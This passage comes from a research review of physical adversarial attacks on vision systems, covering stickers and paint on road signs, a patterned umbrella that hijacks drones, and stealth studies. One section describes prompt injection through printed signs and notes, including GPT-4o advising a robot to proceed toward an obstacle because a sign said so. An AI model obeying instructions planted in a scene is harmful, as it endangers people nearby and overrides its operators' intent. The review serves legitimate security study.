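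These are digital images with no limit on the size of the change, which can make the idea trivial. If a model mistakes an ordinary handwritten 8 for a 3, anyone can name some 3 as the starting point and say that the correct answer changed while the model's output didn't. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) therefore looks for cases within the norm bounds that defences use.

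The researchers worked with handwritten digits, the only image task with models trained to resist fairly large changes. An automated method altered some digits by moving each picture toward the most similar picture of a different digit. One of the researchers altered others by hand in an image editor that limited how much each pixel could change. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. Under the looser of two limits, which let each pixel change by up to 40% of the range from black to white, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 88% of the handmade pictures.

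One defence came with a mathematical proof that it would keep the original label for 87% of test images under any change within a fixed bound. On pictures altered by hand so that the correct answer changed, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it covers only the original label, which people no longer thought was correct. Every defended model agreed with people less often on these pictures than an undefended one did. Jacobsen (2019) had already reported, in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, that training for robustness within a norm bound makes this kind of failure more likely.

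The reason is easiest to see from the smallest change that gives an image a different correct answer:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : h(x+\delta) \text{ is a different label from } h(x)\}$$

$\varepsilon^*(x)$ is the size of the smallest change to image $x$ that alters its correct label, where "I can't tell" doesn't count as a different label. If the bound $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a model that keeps its output fixed everywhere inside the bound must be wrong for some image within it. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller, the model may still fail on larger changes that don't alter the correct label. No single bound suits every image, because $\varepsilon^*$ varies. A few strokes of paint turn a 30 on a speed-limit sign into an 80, while turning a stop sign into a speed-limit sign takes a complete repainting.

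A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to find as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would always put images with the same correct answer closer together than images with different answers, so anyone could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

For physical attacks, whether an unchanged output is a failure also depends on the standard used to judge it. Suppose a vandal changes the 30 on a speed limit sign to an 80, and a car trained to ignore graffiti still outputs 30. The output differs from what a person would read, but 30 is still the legal limit and the safer speed. If a road crew instead covers an 80 with a temporary 30 and the same car still outputs 80, the output is wrong by all three standards. The two changes to the sign can be equally large, so the car can't use a limit on size to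 decide which one to ignore.

### Painted lines and a model that only steers

An end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into steering, acceleration and braking. It doesn't output a sign or lane label to compare with the scene, so only the action standard applies directly.

Boloor, He and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, attacked two driving models in a simulator by painting one or two plain black lines on the road. They tried many positions and angles and recorded how the car steered while the lines were in view. Some patterns made the car leave its lane or crash. The models were more vulnerable on right turns than on straight roads or left turns.

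To find out why, the team traced the strongest activity inside one model back to the parts of the image that caused it. During a normal right turn, that activity came from the yellow line in the middle of the road. With the black lines in place, it came from them instead, and the model steered left. The pattern resembled one from ordinary left turns, in which the model responded to the kerb. From this one case, the team reasonably suspects that the model treated the paint as a barrier.

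The car's response to the attack counts as an error only if the correct path is the same with and without the black lines on the road. Boloor and colleagues say that few drivers would be confused by the lines, because they look like tyre marks. They did not test this, but it is easy to believe for plain black lines. Steering off the road would also be wrong even for a driver who was briefly confused.

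Lines that imitate real lane markings are a harder case, which this study does not cover. If a road crew repaints a lane, a car should follow the new lines. If a vandal paints equally convincing lines and human drivers follow them, keeping to the original lane could put the car in their way. The path the car took before the change is then no longer a reliable guide to the correct one. A test would have to specify the surrounding traffic, the map and any other information the car could use to decide.

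### Written instructions that a robot obeys

A model that recognises everything in a scene correctly can still do the wrong thing if the scene contains written instructions. Some robots now use a vision-language model to choose actions, and the model can read text in the scene and treat it as an order. Besides the police-car test, Burbano and colleagues placed an obstacle in front of a small robotic vehicle, so that the right command was to stop, and added a printed sign telling it to proceed. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in about 4% of cases without the sign and more than 80% with it. The sign had a smaller but still clear effect on a second model, InternVL.

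In one explanation, GPT-4o described the vehicle ahead, quoted the sign correctly and noted that moving forward could cause a collision. It then advised proceeding because the sign suggested that this was safe. Its description of the scene was correct by the image standard, so its mistake was to act on the sign.

Obedience only partly explains why these attacks work. In a driving test, one sign with the word "Proceed" failed, but the same word in slightly different colours succeeded. Burbano and colleagues separated the effects of wording and appearance and found that wording mattered more. Still, in a simulated drone landing, improving the sign's appearance raised success with GPT-4o from 25.5% to 72.75%. A person who had decided to obey a sign wouldn't usually change their mind because of its colour, so these attacks combine an instruction with a pattern tuned to the model. A test meant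 to measure obedience alone should also use the same words in plain black and white.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tests obedience separately from reading in another way, by giving the text directly to the robot's language model instead of through a camera. Any failure then comes from the model's response to the words, but the success rates are an upper bound because a robot using a camera would sometimes misread them. Camera tests suggest that reading is often not much of an obstacle. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* reports over 80% success on a ground vehicle despite changes in distance, lighting and text angle.

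Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested plain notes without tuning their appearance. They photographed a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets, with one of twenty misleading notes in view. Some notes looked like ordinary workplace labels, while others stated a new sorting rule, were written as if by an operator, or contradicted the command. The notes worked in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. In nearly every successful case, the model's explanation mentioned the note.

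The team found those mentions by searching for keywords, and a model's stated reason may not be what caused its choice. The tests also used still photographs and older models, so the rates may not apply to a moving robot or a current system. Counterintuitively, GPT-4o and Gemini were easier to mislead when the command spelled out the full sorting rule than when it only named the basket for a piece of fruit.

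Some of these notes also make the correct answer uncertain. One kind was a fake safety or maintenance notice that the correct basket was out of use. If a supervisor had really posted that note, a sensible worker would obey it. The image would be the same whether a supervisor or an attacker had posted it, so the image alone can't determine what the robot should do. A note that would also fool a careful worker is a forgery in the same sense as the counterfeit stop sign.

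Studies also differ in what they count as success. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which tests models for wearable devices, includes a case in which a false sign points away from the real exit. The attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong direction without mentioning the sign as its source. This makes sense for an assistant that advises a person, because someone who is told "the sign points right" can look at the sign and judge for themselves. But a robot arm that follows a misleading note and uses the wrong basket has failed even if it mentions the note.

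A robot could avoid the problem by ignoring all text. When Samarakoon and colleagues masked the text in their photographs, every attack failed, but they note that masking may interfere with tasks that require reading labels. A robot could instead accept instructions only from known people, which might work in a home. Burbano and colleagues argue that this would fail on a public street, where a car may need to follow a sign held by a road worker it has never encountered. They think a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and task.

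That judgement is easier when the correct action doesn't depend on who wrote the words in the scene. In another test by Burbano and colleagues, a simulated drone chose between a clear roof and one strewn with debris. It always picked the clear roof when there was no sign, but it picked the other roof in 92% of runs when a sign marked it as safe to land on. No one can make that landing safe by putting up a sign, just as no road worker can make it right to drive into an obstacle, so scenes like these are fair tests. In the basket task, the correct action does depend on who wrote the words, so a researcher has to tell the robot whose instructions count before calling its obedience an error.

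## Whether people notice and whether they act

A pattern that leaves the correct answer unchanged still fails if somebody takes it down before it works. In the formula for comparing an attacker's options, this risk is $d$, which the invented example set at 0.1 for stickers and 0.4 for a bag. Papers on physical attacks often imply that $d$ is low by calling a pattern "stealthy" or "imperceptible". Researchers usually support this by showing people pictures and asking how the pictures look, but $d$ also depends on things other than appearance.

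### Four questions about an observer

A claim of stealth can mean that a person can't tell the altered scene from the original, that the altered scene looks natural, that it doesn't draw attention, or that nobody who sees it would intervene. The same object can meet some of these conditions and not others. The answers in this table are guesses, meant only to illustrate this.

| Scene | Can a person tell it from the original? | Does it look natural? | Does it draw attention? | Would someone intervene? |
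|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign with a very faint tint | No | Yes | No | No |
| Stop sign with stickers that resemble graffiti | Yes | Yes | Seldom | Seldom |
| New advertisement on a bus shelter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stop sign with a square of coloured noise | Yes | No | Probably | Perhaps |
| Stop sign under a bag | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| Convincing counterfeit stop sign on an open road | Yes | Yes | Among people who know the road | Probably, once one of them reports it |

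Many observers can't compare a scene with its original. A driver on an unfamiliar road, for example, never saw the stop sign before it was altered and can only judge whether it looks like stop signs in general. An invisible change guarantees that no one will intervene because of how the scene looks, but most attackers need much less than that, since people also leave alone things they can see, such as advertisements.

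### Who is looking, and for how long

An observer's role determines what they can do and whether they consider it their job. A driver who sees stickers on a stop sign may stop as usual and never report them, while a road inspector has a duty to do so. A guard at a face recognition checkpoint can act within seconds, but someone who reviews the recordings a week later may identify the attacker and is too late to stop the attack.

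Some observers don't mind the change, or welcome it, like the viewers of a pirated boxing match. A person who opposes police plate readers may notice a neighbour's altered number plate and say nothing. In these cases, a study that measures only the visibility of the change will overestimate $d$.

What people already know can make them more or less likely to notice a change or act on it. Someone who passes a junction every day may notice a new sticker that a visitor would miss, but may also have seen so much graffiti there that they ignore it. A person who has read about adversarial stickers might report a pattern that others take for vandalism, so after a widely publicized attack, the next attacker may face more suspicious observers.

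Viewing time can change what people think an object is. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, or 71 in some sessions. Ten flashes of random high-contrast noise followed each picture. The person then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

The team had altered some of the pictures so that ten image classifiers would give the opposite label. To make these changes more likely to affect people too, they added a layer to each classifier that blurs the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. People could see the alteration, but the team judged that it would not change the answer of someone with unlimited time.

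Any visible noise might make a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so the experiment included two controls. In one, the team turned the computed alteration upside down before adding it, which kept the amount and kind of noise nearly the same. In the other, the picture showed neither of the two options. For example, an aeroplane altered towards "dog" might appear in a session about cats and dogs. Both answers were then wrong, so the team could test whether the alteration affected which one people chose. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that alterations which transfer strongly between models also influence people's choices when pictures are shown this briefly.

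Defining $h(x)$ as the answer a careful person would give therefore assumes that the person has enough time to look carefully. Brief viewing may help an attacker by leaving people less time to notice a pattern. But it could hurt an attacker who needs people to read the object correctly, if the pattern also misleads them at a glance. The experiment doesn't show that drivers would misread an altered road sign, because drivers have far more time to look than its participants did. At 50 km/h, a driver who can read a sign from 50 metres away has 3.6 seconds before reaching it, and can look again.

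### Asking whether a picture looks natural

An early attempt to measure stealth came with a method for disguising large patterns. AdvCam, which Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) describe in *Adversarial Camouflage*, makes a pattern resemble something common, such as a stain on a sign or the bark of a tree. The attacker chooses the region to change and a reference picture with the desired look, and then minimises

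$$\mathcal{L} = (\mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_m) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{adv}$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_s$ grows as the texture and colours depart from those of the reference picture, $\mathcal{L}_c$ grows as the original content disappears, and $\mathcal{L}_m$ penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ falls as the model's output moves towards the attacker's label. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of fooling the model relative to preserving the disguise. For the rating study, the team raised $\lambda$ in steps until the attack worked, to avoid spoiling the disguise more than necessary.

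They then asked 130 online workers whether individual pictures were "natural and realistic" and collected 1,953 judgements. The pictures came from three kinds of attack, and the team included only those that had fooled the model.

| Kind of attack | Judged "natural and realistic" |
|---|---|
| Plain adversarial patch | 19.0% |
| Small pixel changes, at most 16 out of 255 | 77.3% |
| AdvCam's camouflaged pattern | 80.7% |

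The difference between the plain patch and the other two is too large to be chance. Duan and colleagues also conclude that their pattern is as stealthy as small pixel changes, although its size has no limit. The 3.4-point difference in the pattern's favour may well be noise, since each percentage has a reported uncertainty of about 1.5 points.

The workers saw no unaltered photographs, so we don't know how often they would have called one natural. A rate of 82% would mean the camouflage was nearly perfect, while a rate of 98% would mean people rejected many camouflaged pictures because of the alteration.

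All the pictures in the rating study were digital, which especially favours the small pixel changes. When the team printed patterns and photographed them, those changes had to reach 128 out of 255, eight times the limit in the rating study, to make a model output "street sign". In another physical test, on a sports jersey, the changes failed even at that size. Nobody rated the printed versions, so the 77.3% applies to pictures that might not work as physical attacks.

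The question also didn't test whether people would notice the object, because the workers were paid to look at each picture and couldn't overlook it. Nor did it ask whether the object fitted its surroundings or what they would do about it. Snow on a stop sign, for example, can look realistic but still be strange in July.

### SCOOTER and the meaning of "no difference"

Later papers made stronger claims that their attacks were imperceptible, but few tested those claims carefully on people. *SCOOTER*, by Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), provides a standard procedure for such tests on unrestricted adversarial examples, which here means alterations with no norm bound on pixel values.

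The definition starts from an original image $x$ that has exactly one correct label, which the model gets right. An altered image $x'$ must then meet three conditions:

$$h(x') = h(x), \qquad f(x') \neq h(x'), \qquad \big|\,\mathbb{E}[R(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R(x)]\,\big| \le \Delta$$

As in Hosseini and Poovendran's definition, people must still give the image its original label while the model gets it wrong, but $h$ is now the label that most people give. SCOOTER adds a third condition, on appearance. $R$ is a person's rating of how real or modified an image looks, and the mean ratings of altered and original images must differ by no more than a tolerance $\Delta$. People rate the altered image on its own, so this condition concerns whether an image looks unedited. An image can meet it even if the change would be obvious beside the original.

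An altered image should be compared with the collection the originals came from, not with an ideal of realism. If the originals are blurry snapshots, the altered image can be blurry too. This standard could suit road signs, where it is fair to compare an altered sign with the others in its town, including the dirty and defaced ones.

Participants first took a test for colour blindness and had to pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. They then rated 106 images from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real". Fifty were originals, fifty came from one attack, and six were attention checks. People spent about six to eight seconds on each image.

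Researchers often compare two sets of ratings with an ordinary significance test and treat "no significant difference" as proof that people can't tell the difference. But a study with few participants or erratic ratings will often fail to detect even a large difference. Fazlija and colleagues instead use an equivalence test, which assumes the difference is too large to count as equivalent unless the data rule that out.

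Let $D$ be the mean rating of the originals minus that of the altered images, and $SE$ its standard error, a measure of how much $D$ would vary between repeated studies. With bounds of ±0.2, a large sample and the usual 5% level, both of these must hold:

$$\frac{D+0.2}{SE} > 1.645 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{D-0.2}{SE} < -1.645$$

The left condition rules out altered images looking more real than the originals by 0.2 or more, and the right condition rules out the originals looking more real than the altered images by that much. Two hypothetical studies show how the tests can give different results.

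| Study | $D$ | $SE$ | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0.40 | No significant difference | Equivalence not shown |
| Large | 0.05 | 0.02 | Significant difference | Equivalence shown |

A paper based on the small study might call the change imperceptible, even though the data are compatible with a difference of more than one point. The large study detects a difference and shows that it is tiny.

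The researchers chose the bounds of ±0.2 by drawing 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of their first three experiments and recording how the mean rating of the original images varied. The bounds reflect ordinary variation between groups of raters, not the smallest difference that would lead a driver or guard to act, which nobody has measured.

In total, 346 people completed the study, between 50 and 74 for each of six attacks. SemAdv, by Hosseini and Poovendran, shifts the colours of a picture, and cAdv, by Bhattad and colleagues, recolours it. Natural Color Fool recolours parts of a picture with colours typical of that kind of scene. The other three attacks use diffusion models, a kind of image generator. The attacks targeted a classifier trained to resist small pixel changes.

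| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Original images, mean rating | Altered images, mean rating | Difference | GPT-4o's mean rating of altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | −0.91 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | −1.41 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | −1.50 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | −1.51 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | +0.50 |
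| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | −0.63 |

None of the six passed the equivalence test. Failing that test doesn't by itself prove that people can see a difference, but even the smallest difference here was more than five times the allowed 0.2, and the p-value for the upper bound was 1.000 in every case. People could clearly tell that many of these images were altered.

Natural Color Fool fooled the classifier most often and was the easiest for people to spot, while AdvPP fooled it least often and was the hardest to spot. Fazlija and colleagues see no correlation between how often an attack fools the classifier and how well it escapes people's notice. The extremes in the table suggest a trade-off, but six attacks are too few to establish one.

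Earlier researchers had claimed that unrestricted attacks like these were imperceptible. Fazlija and colleagues say the telltale colours of the three recolouring attacks are also visible, though fainter, in the original papers' sample images. They suggest that the earlier researchers may have picked favourable samples, and that the more robust classifier in the SCOOTER study may take more noticeable changes to fool.

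Ratings of the original photographs also depended on which altered images were shown with them. The originals averaged about 0.9 to 1.0 in four of the experiments but only 0.59 alongside AdvPP's images, which suggests that subtle alterations made people doubt genuine photographs. A guard who has to watch for subtle disguises might likewise stop more innocent people.

The team also gave GPT-4o the task, with instructions adapted from the participants'. It rated original images at 1.81 on average and rated between 89% and 95% of the altered images from four of the attacks negatively. The share was 61% for ACA and 29% for AdvPP. GPT-4o could rate a full set of 2,966 images for about $4.90, compared with $293 for a study on people, so it is a cheap way to discard clumsy attacks. An attack that passes this screen may still fail with people, as AdvPP did. Standard automatic measures of image quality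 did worse than GPT-4o, and their combined ranking put Natural Color Fool first.

These results come from unusually alert observers. The study's title was a question about how good they were at detecting modified images, the instructions showed them what edits look like, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. Someone waiting for a bus has none of this preparation. An attack's mean rating may also understate the threat, because an attacker can generate many images and use only the most convincing one.

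The question doesn't suit physical attacks, because a photograph of a stop sign covered in computed stickers is unedited, so a participant who followed the instructions could correctly rate it "definitely real". Researchers who adapt SCOOTER to physical objects would have to ask about the object and its setting instead of the photograph.

### An umbrella on a dry day

FlyTrap (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that is entirely visible and depends on people finding it unremarkable. The target is a drone that automatically follows a person. The attacker opens an umbrella with a printed pattern and points it at the drone, which then flies closer. A criminal might use this to capture a police drone, or a stalking victim might use it to capture the stalker's drone.

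The drone's tracking model draws a box around the person in each frame, and the control software moves the drone to keep that box the same size. The pattern makes the model draw a much smaller box on part of the umbrella. The software treats the smaller box as a person who has moved away and flies the drone forward until the box regains its original size. Since an object's length in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, the drone stops at

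$$d_1 = \lambda\, r\, d_0$$

where $d_0$ is the starting distance, $\lambda$ is the umbrella's length divided by the person's, and $r$ is the false box's length divided by the umbrella's. If the umbrella is as long as the person ($\lambda = 1$) and the false box is half as long as the umbrella, a drone that starts 12 metres away stops at six.

For the drone to come even closer, $r$ has to fall during the approach, so the team simulated the drone's view at several decreasing distances and designed one pattern for all of them. As the camera resolves more of the pattern's detail, the box covers a smaller part of the umbrella.

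They tested this on a drone they had built, using four tracking models whose workings they knew completely. For safety, a person carried the drone towards the umbrella, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres, until the box returned to its original size. The team tried the progressive patterns on two of the models, and the drone came within half a metre in every trial. Patterns made without the simulated approach never brought it that close. All the patterns brought the drone within nine metres every time, roughly the range of a net gun, but this is a weak result because some trials began closer than that. Carrying the drone by hand also left out the effects of real flight.

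The team then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing how their trackers worked.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Started within range | Started within range | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Started within range | Started within range | 80% |

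Only one of the umbrellas worked on these drones. The team had designed its pattern against a tracker called MixFormer without the simulated approach, and the pattern looks somewhat like a standing person. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten tests, so hiding behind an umbrella does not by itself explain why the patterned one worked.

A printed photograph of a person is a more serious alternative that requires no knowledge of machine learning. In digital tests, Xie and colleagues put a photograph of the tracked person on the umbrella and scored how reliably the MixFormer tracker locked on to a small part of it. The photograph scored 46.3%, slightly better than the 42.0% for the kind of pattern that later worked on the commercial drones. The progressive pattern scored 78.7%, and designed patterns also worked better than photographs when the person and place were new. But the team did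 not report flying the commercial drones at a printed photograph, so we don't know whether attacking those drones required a computed pattern.

To test stealth, the team surveyed 200 people in the United States. They first showed a video of a crowd in which one person held an umbrella, and asked whether the viewer noticed that person. Of the 200, 116 did not, 65 noticed but paid little attention, and 19 paid special attention. Most participants (158) thought using an umbrella when it isn't raining is not abnormal.

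The participants then compared the adversarial umbrella with eight umbrellas that anyone can buy. About 13% chose it as the most eye-catching, tying it for third place. Ten people chose it as the most suspicious, and only three thought someone could use it for something illegal. Roughly a quarter found none of the nine suspicious.

Context matters more than image quality here because the pattern doesn't need to look like anything in particular. People expect umbrellas to have bright, odd designs, so this one doesn't have to pass for an unaltered object. The same pattern would look wrong on a stop sign, and someone who opened an umbrella inside a bank would stand out even if its pattern were tasteful. The first part of the survey addresses this better than a rating of the picture would, because it shows the umbrella in use among other people.

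The survey still doesn't show that the attack would go unnoticed. The first question mentioned a person with an umbrella, which may have prompted people to remember one. Respondents then had to choose the most suspicious of nine umbrellas, and the 190 who did not pick this one may still have found it suspicious. They were also asked about someone holding an umbrella, whereas the attacker points it at a drone and, for the best results, crouches to hide completely behind it, which a passer-by might find much stranger.

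The survey also did not include drone operators, whose reactions matter more than those of passers-by in some versions of the attack. A passer-by has little power over the drone, and one who saw a stalker's drone might support the attacker. The operator sees the scene through the drone's camera and can respond immediately. On the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the controller's screen also shows the tracking box, so an attentive operator could see it jump to a small part of the umbrella.

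### Measuring intervention directly

None of these studies recorded whether anyone would have stopped an attack. For one passer-by, the chance of intervening is

$$r_p = P(\text{notices}) \times P(\text{finds it wrong} \mid \text{notices}) \times P(\text{acts} \mid \text{finds it wrong})$$

Surveys of appearance mostly concern the middle factor. If $n$ people pass before the attack works, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them intervenes is

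$$d = 1-(1-r_p)^n$$

Suppose that one passer-by in a thousand would report or remove some stickers. On a quiet road where 100 people pass in time, $d$ is about 10%, but on a busy one with 2,000 it is about 86%. A pattern that 99.9% of people ignore could therefore still be a poor choice on the busy road. These figures assume that people decide independently, which they don't, because they may think that someone else has already reported the stickers.

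A direct study could put altered signs on a private site, such as a large campus, with the owner's permission. The signs would stand along a path closed to vehicles, so that nobody's safety depends on them. Researchers would randomly assign each sign to one of five conditions: clean, ordinary graffiti, computed stickers, random stickers of the same size and colours, or a bag. The main result would be the number of people who pass, recorded by a counter, before somebody reports or removes the alteration. Comparing the computed stickers with the random ones would show whether the design itself makes people more likely to intervene.

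The researchers could also interview some people just after they pass. They would first ask whether anything about the path stood out, without mentioning a sign. Next they would show a photograph of the sign and ask whether it looked out of place. They would then ask what the person had done or would do, and finally show the clean sign beside it. This order keeps later questions from giving away the answers to earlier ones, and the same people answer all four questions.

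The attacker's choice can determine how precise the study has to be. In the invented stop-sign example, an attacker who downloads a free sticker template pays 50 to place the stickers, which are then worth $1{,}950 - 3{,}000d$, compared with 1,390 for the bag. The stickers are the better choice only while $d$ is below about 0.19, which corresponds to an $r_p$ of about 0.2% with 100 passers-by. To show with 95% confidence that $r_p$ is lower than this, the study would need about 1,450 people to pass without anyone intervening. A survey of 200 people is too small to show this, even if all of them say they would do nothing.

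People on a campus path may behave differently from drivers, who have less time and can't easily stop to remove a sticker. For drivers, a simulator could include a button for reporting hazards and a long route with many ordinary signs, so that the altered sign isn't obviously the purpose of the test. For the drone attack, the participants would be drone operators. Each would use a real controller connected to a simulated drone to follow a walking person, who would at some point open a black umbrella, an umbrella with a photograph on it, or one with the computed pattern. The researchers would record how far away the drone was when the operator took over.

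## From a misread image to a changed outcome

Even if nobody removes the stickers from a stop sign, the car may correct the detector's error. A detector that misses the sign in one frame passes its output to other software, which may have information from earlier frames, a map or other sensors. The car may also have a human driver. An attacker can make the car run the sign only if none of these corrects the error.

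### Where a car can correct an error

Not every car has every step in this table.

| Step | Possible effect on a missed stop sign | Possible effect on a false stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Carries a recently detected sign through a few missed frames | Filters out a sign that appears in only a frame or two |
| Spatial memory | Keeps a detected sign until the car passes it | Keeps the false sign as well |
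| Map | Supplies the sign that the camera missed | Gives a reason to doubt the sign, unless it could be new |
| Other sensors | Detect cross traffic or a pedestrian | Seldom help, because there may be a real object there |
| Planning and control | Slow the car at any junction | Limit sudden braking |
| Human driver | Reads the sign and brakes | Overrides the braking |

A typical tracker starts a record of an object after detecting it in several consecutive frames and deletes the record after missing the object in several more. One common setting deletes the record after six missed frames, or 0.3 seconds at 20 frames a second. A single missed frame therefore has no effect. But tracking can prolong an error. Li and colleagues describe a digital attack called Tracker Hijacking, which alters only a few frames and causes a long tracking failure.

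### Stop signs and braking distance

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether stickers that hide a stop sign from a detector would also make a car run the sign. They used three published methods: the detector version of RP2, a sticker method by Eykholt and colleagues; SIB, by Zhao and colleagues; and FTE, by Jia and colleagues.

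The team printed full-sized signs, filmed them at the roadside from distances of 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often each of four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. In a driving simulator, they then randomly deleted the car's sign detections to match those rates. A tracker, a planner and controllers, partly taken from existing driving software, processed the remaining detections.

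The simulation ran ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. No attack made the car cross the stop line in any setting where it stopped for a clean sign, even though the detectors' average miss rate over the nine ranges was as high as 71.2%.

The 71.2% figure is for RP2 against YOLOv2, a detector that never found even a clean sign from beyond 20 metres. Its miss rate on clean signs, averaged the same way, is 66.4%, so the stickers added only about five percentage points.

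The distance at which the detector misses the sign also matters. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$D = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 30 mph, with hard braking at 6 m/s², this is 15 metres. YOLOv3 still detected the sign with SIB's stickers in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker had a record of it before the car had to brake.

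The team then redesigned two of the methods, RP2 and FTE, around the braking distance. Earlier designers had sampled all sign sizes in the picture equally often. But a sign's size $s$ in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the number of frames a car records at each size is proportional to $1/s^2$, with far more small signs than large ones. The team sampled sizes from this distribution instead and excluded distances at which the car could no longer stop. In six combinations of pattern and speed, the violation rate rose from zero to between 10% and 100%, averaging about 70%.

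Whether the original patterns failed also depended on how hard the car braked. At 35 mph, a car needs about 20 metres to stop with hard braking (6 m/s²) but 36 metres with gentle braking (3.4 m/s²), and a detector is more likely to miss a sign that far away. With gentle braking, the original FTE pattern caused violations in 20% of runs when the tracker deleted a sign after six missed frames, and in 50% when it deleted one after five. With hard braking and the same trackers, the pattern caused none.

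The result also does not extend to all hiding attacks. With a published T-shirt pattern meant to hide a pedestrian, collisions occurred in about 47% of simulated runs before redesign and 82% afterwards. Wang, Luo and colleagues gave no collision rate for an ordinary T-shirt, so it is unclear how many of these collisions the pattern caused.

Deleting detections at random may also understate the danger, because it makes long runs of misses less likely. If a detector has an independent 60% chance of missing each frame, it misses any given six frames in a row only 4.7% of the time. If the misses cluster, a detector with the same miss rate could miss enough frames in a row for the tracker to drop the sign.

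### Four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, an overlapping team, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), tested hiding attacks on cars sold to the public. They borrowed or rented four recent models from four of the best-selling brands in the United States and labelled them C1 to C4 to protect the manufacturers. Each car has a camera that reads signs and a display that shows them to the driver.

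The team had no access to the cars' models, so these were transfer attacks. They reproduced RP2, SIB and FTE, and designed each pattern on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. For each setup, they drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph, in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a 25 mph limit as the car passed the speed limit sign. Every car displayed the clean signs in all three runs.

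| Car | Sign | Combinations tested | Combinations that succeeded | Remembers a hidden sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 6 | 0 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in every run. The other two, RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLOv5, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Published transfer rates were a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and failed on every car.

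The team did not test plain stickers of the same size, so we can't be sure that the design caused the result on C2. The four other patterns that failed against C2's stop-sign function are a rough control, since they show that the function still worked on some altered signs.

Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales by five brands, but the researchers tested one model from each of four brands, and models from the same brand may use different systems. The tests are better treated as four case studies.

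### Spatial memory

To find out why so many attacks failed, the team parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, then hid the sign. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 responded every time as if the sign were still there. The team calls this spatial memorisation, meaning that the car keeps a detected sign in memory until it passes the sign's position, however long that takes.

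This makes it harder to hide a sign, because the attack must work every time the car has a chance to memorise it. It also makes it easier to add a false sign, because that attack has to work only once.

Let $d$ be the distance from which the car can detect the sign, $v$ its speed and $t$ the time it needs to memorise a sign. The number of chances during the approach is

$$m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

If the attack succeeds with probability $x$ at each chance, independently of the others, then

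$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

The first formula multiplies the probabilities of success at every chance. The second subtracts from one the probability that the attack fails every time. For five chances, the results are:

| $x$ | Hiding succeeds | Appearing succeeds | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 41.0% | 41.0 |
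| 0.5 | 3.1% | 96.9% | 93.8 |
| 0.9 | 59.0% | 99.999% | 41.0 |

Wang, Xie and colleagues describe the difference as at least 93.8 points, but 93.8 is the maximum for five chances. The difference is $1-x^m-(1-x)^m$, which is largest at $x=0.5$ and falls to zero as $x$ approaches 0 or 1. An attack that nearly always works can therefore hide a sign even from a car that stores its earlier detections.

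Success rates vary with distance, so the team divided the approach into $n$ equal ranges and measured the share of frames $f_i$ in which the attack worked in each. Every range contains $m/n$ chances, which gives

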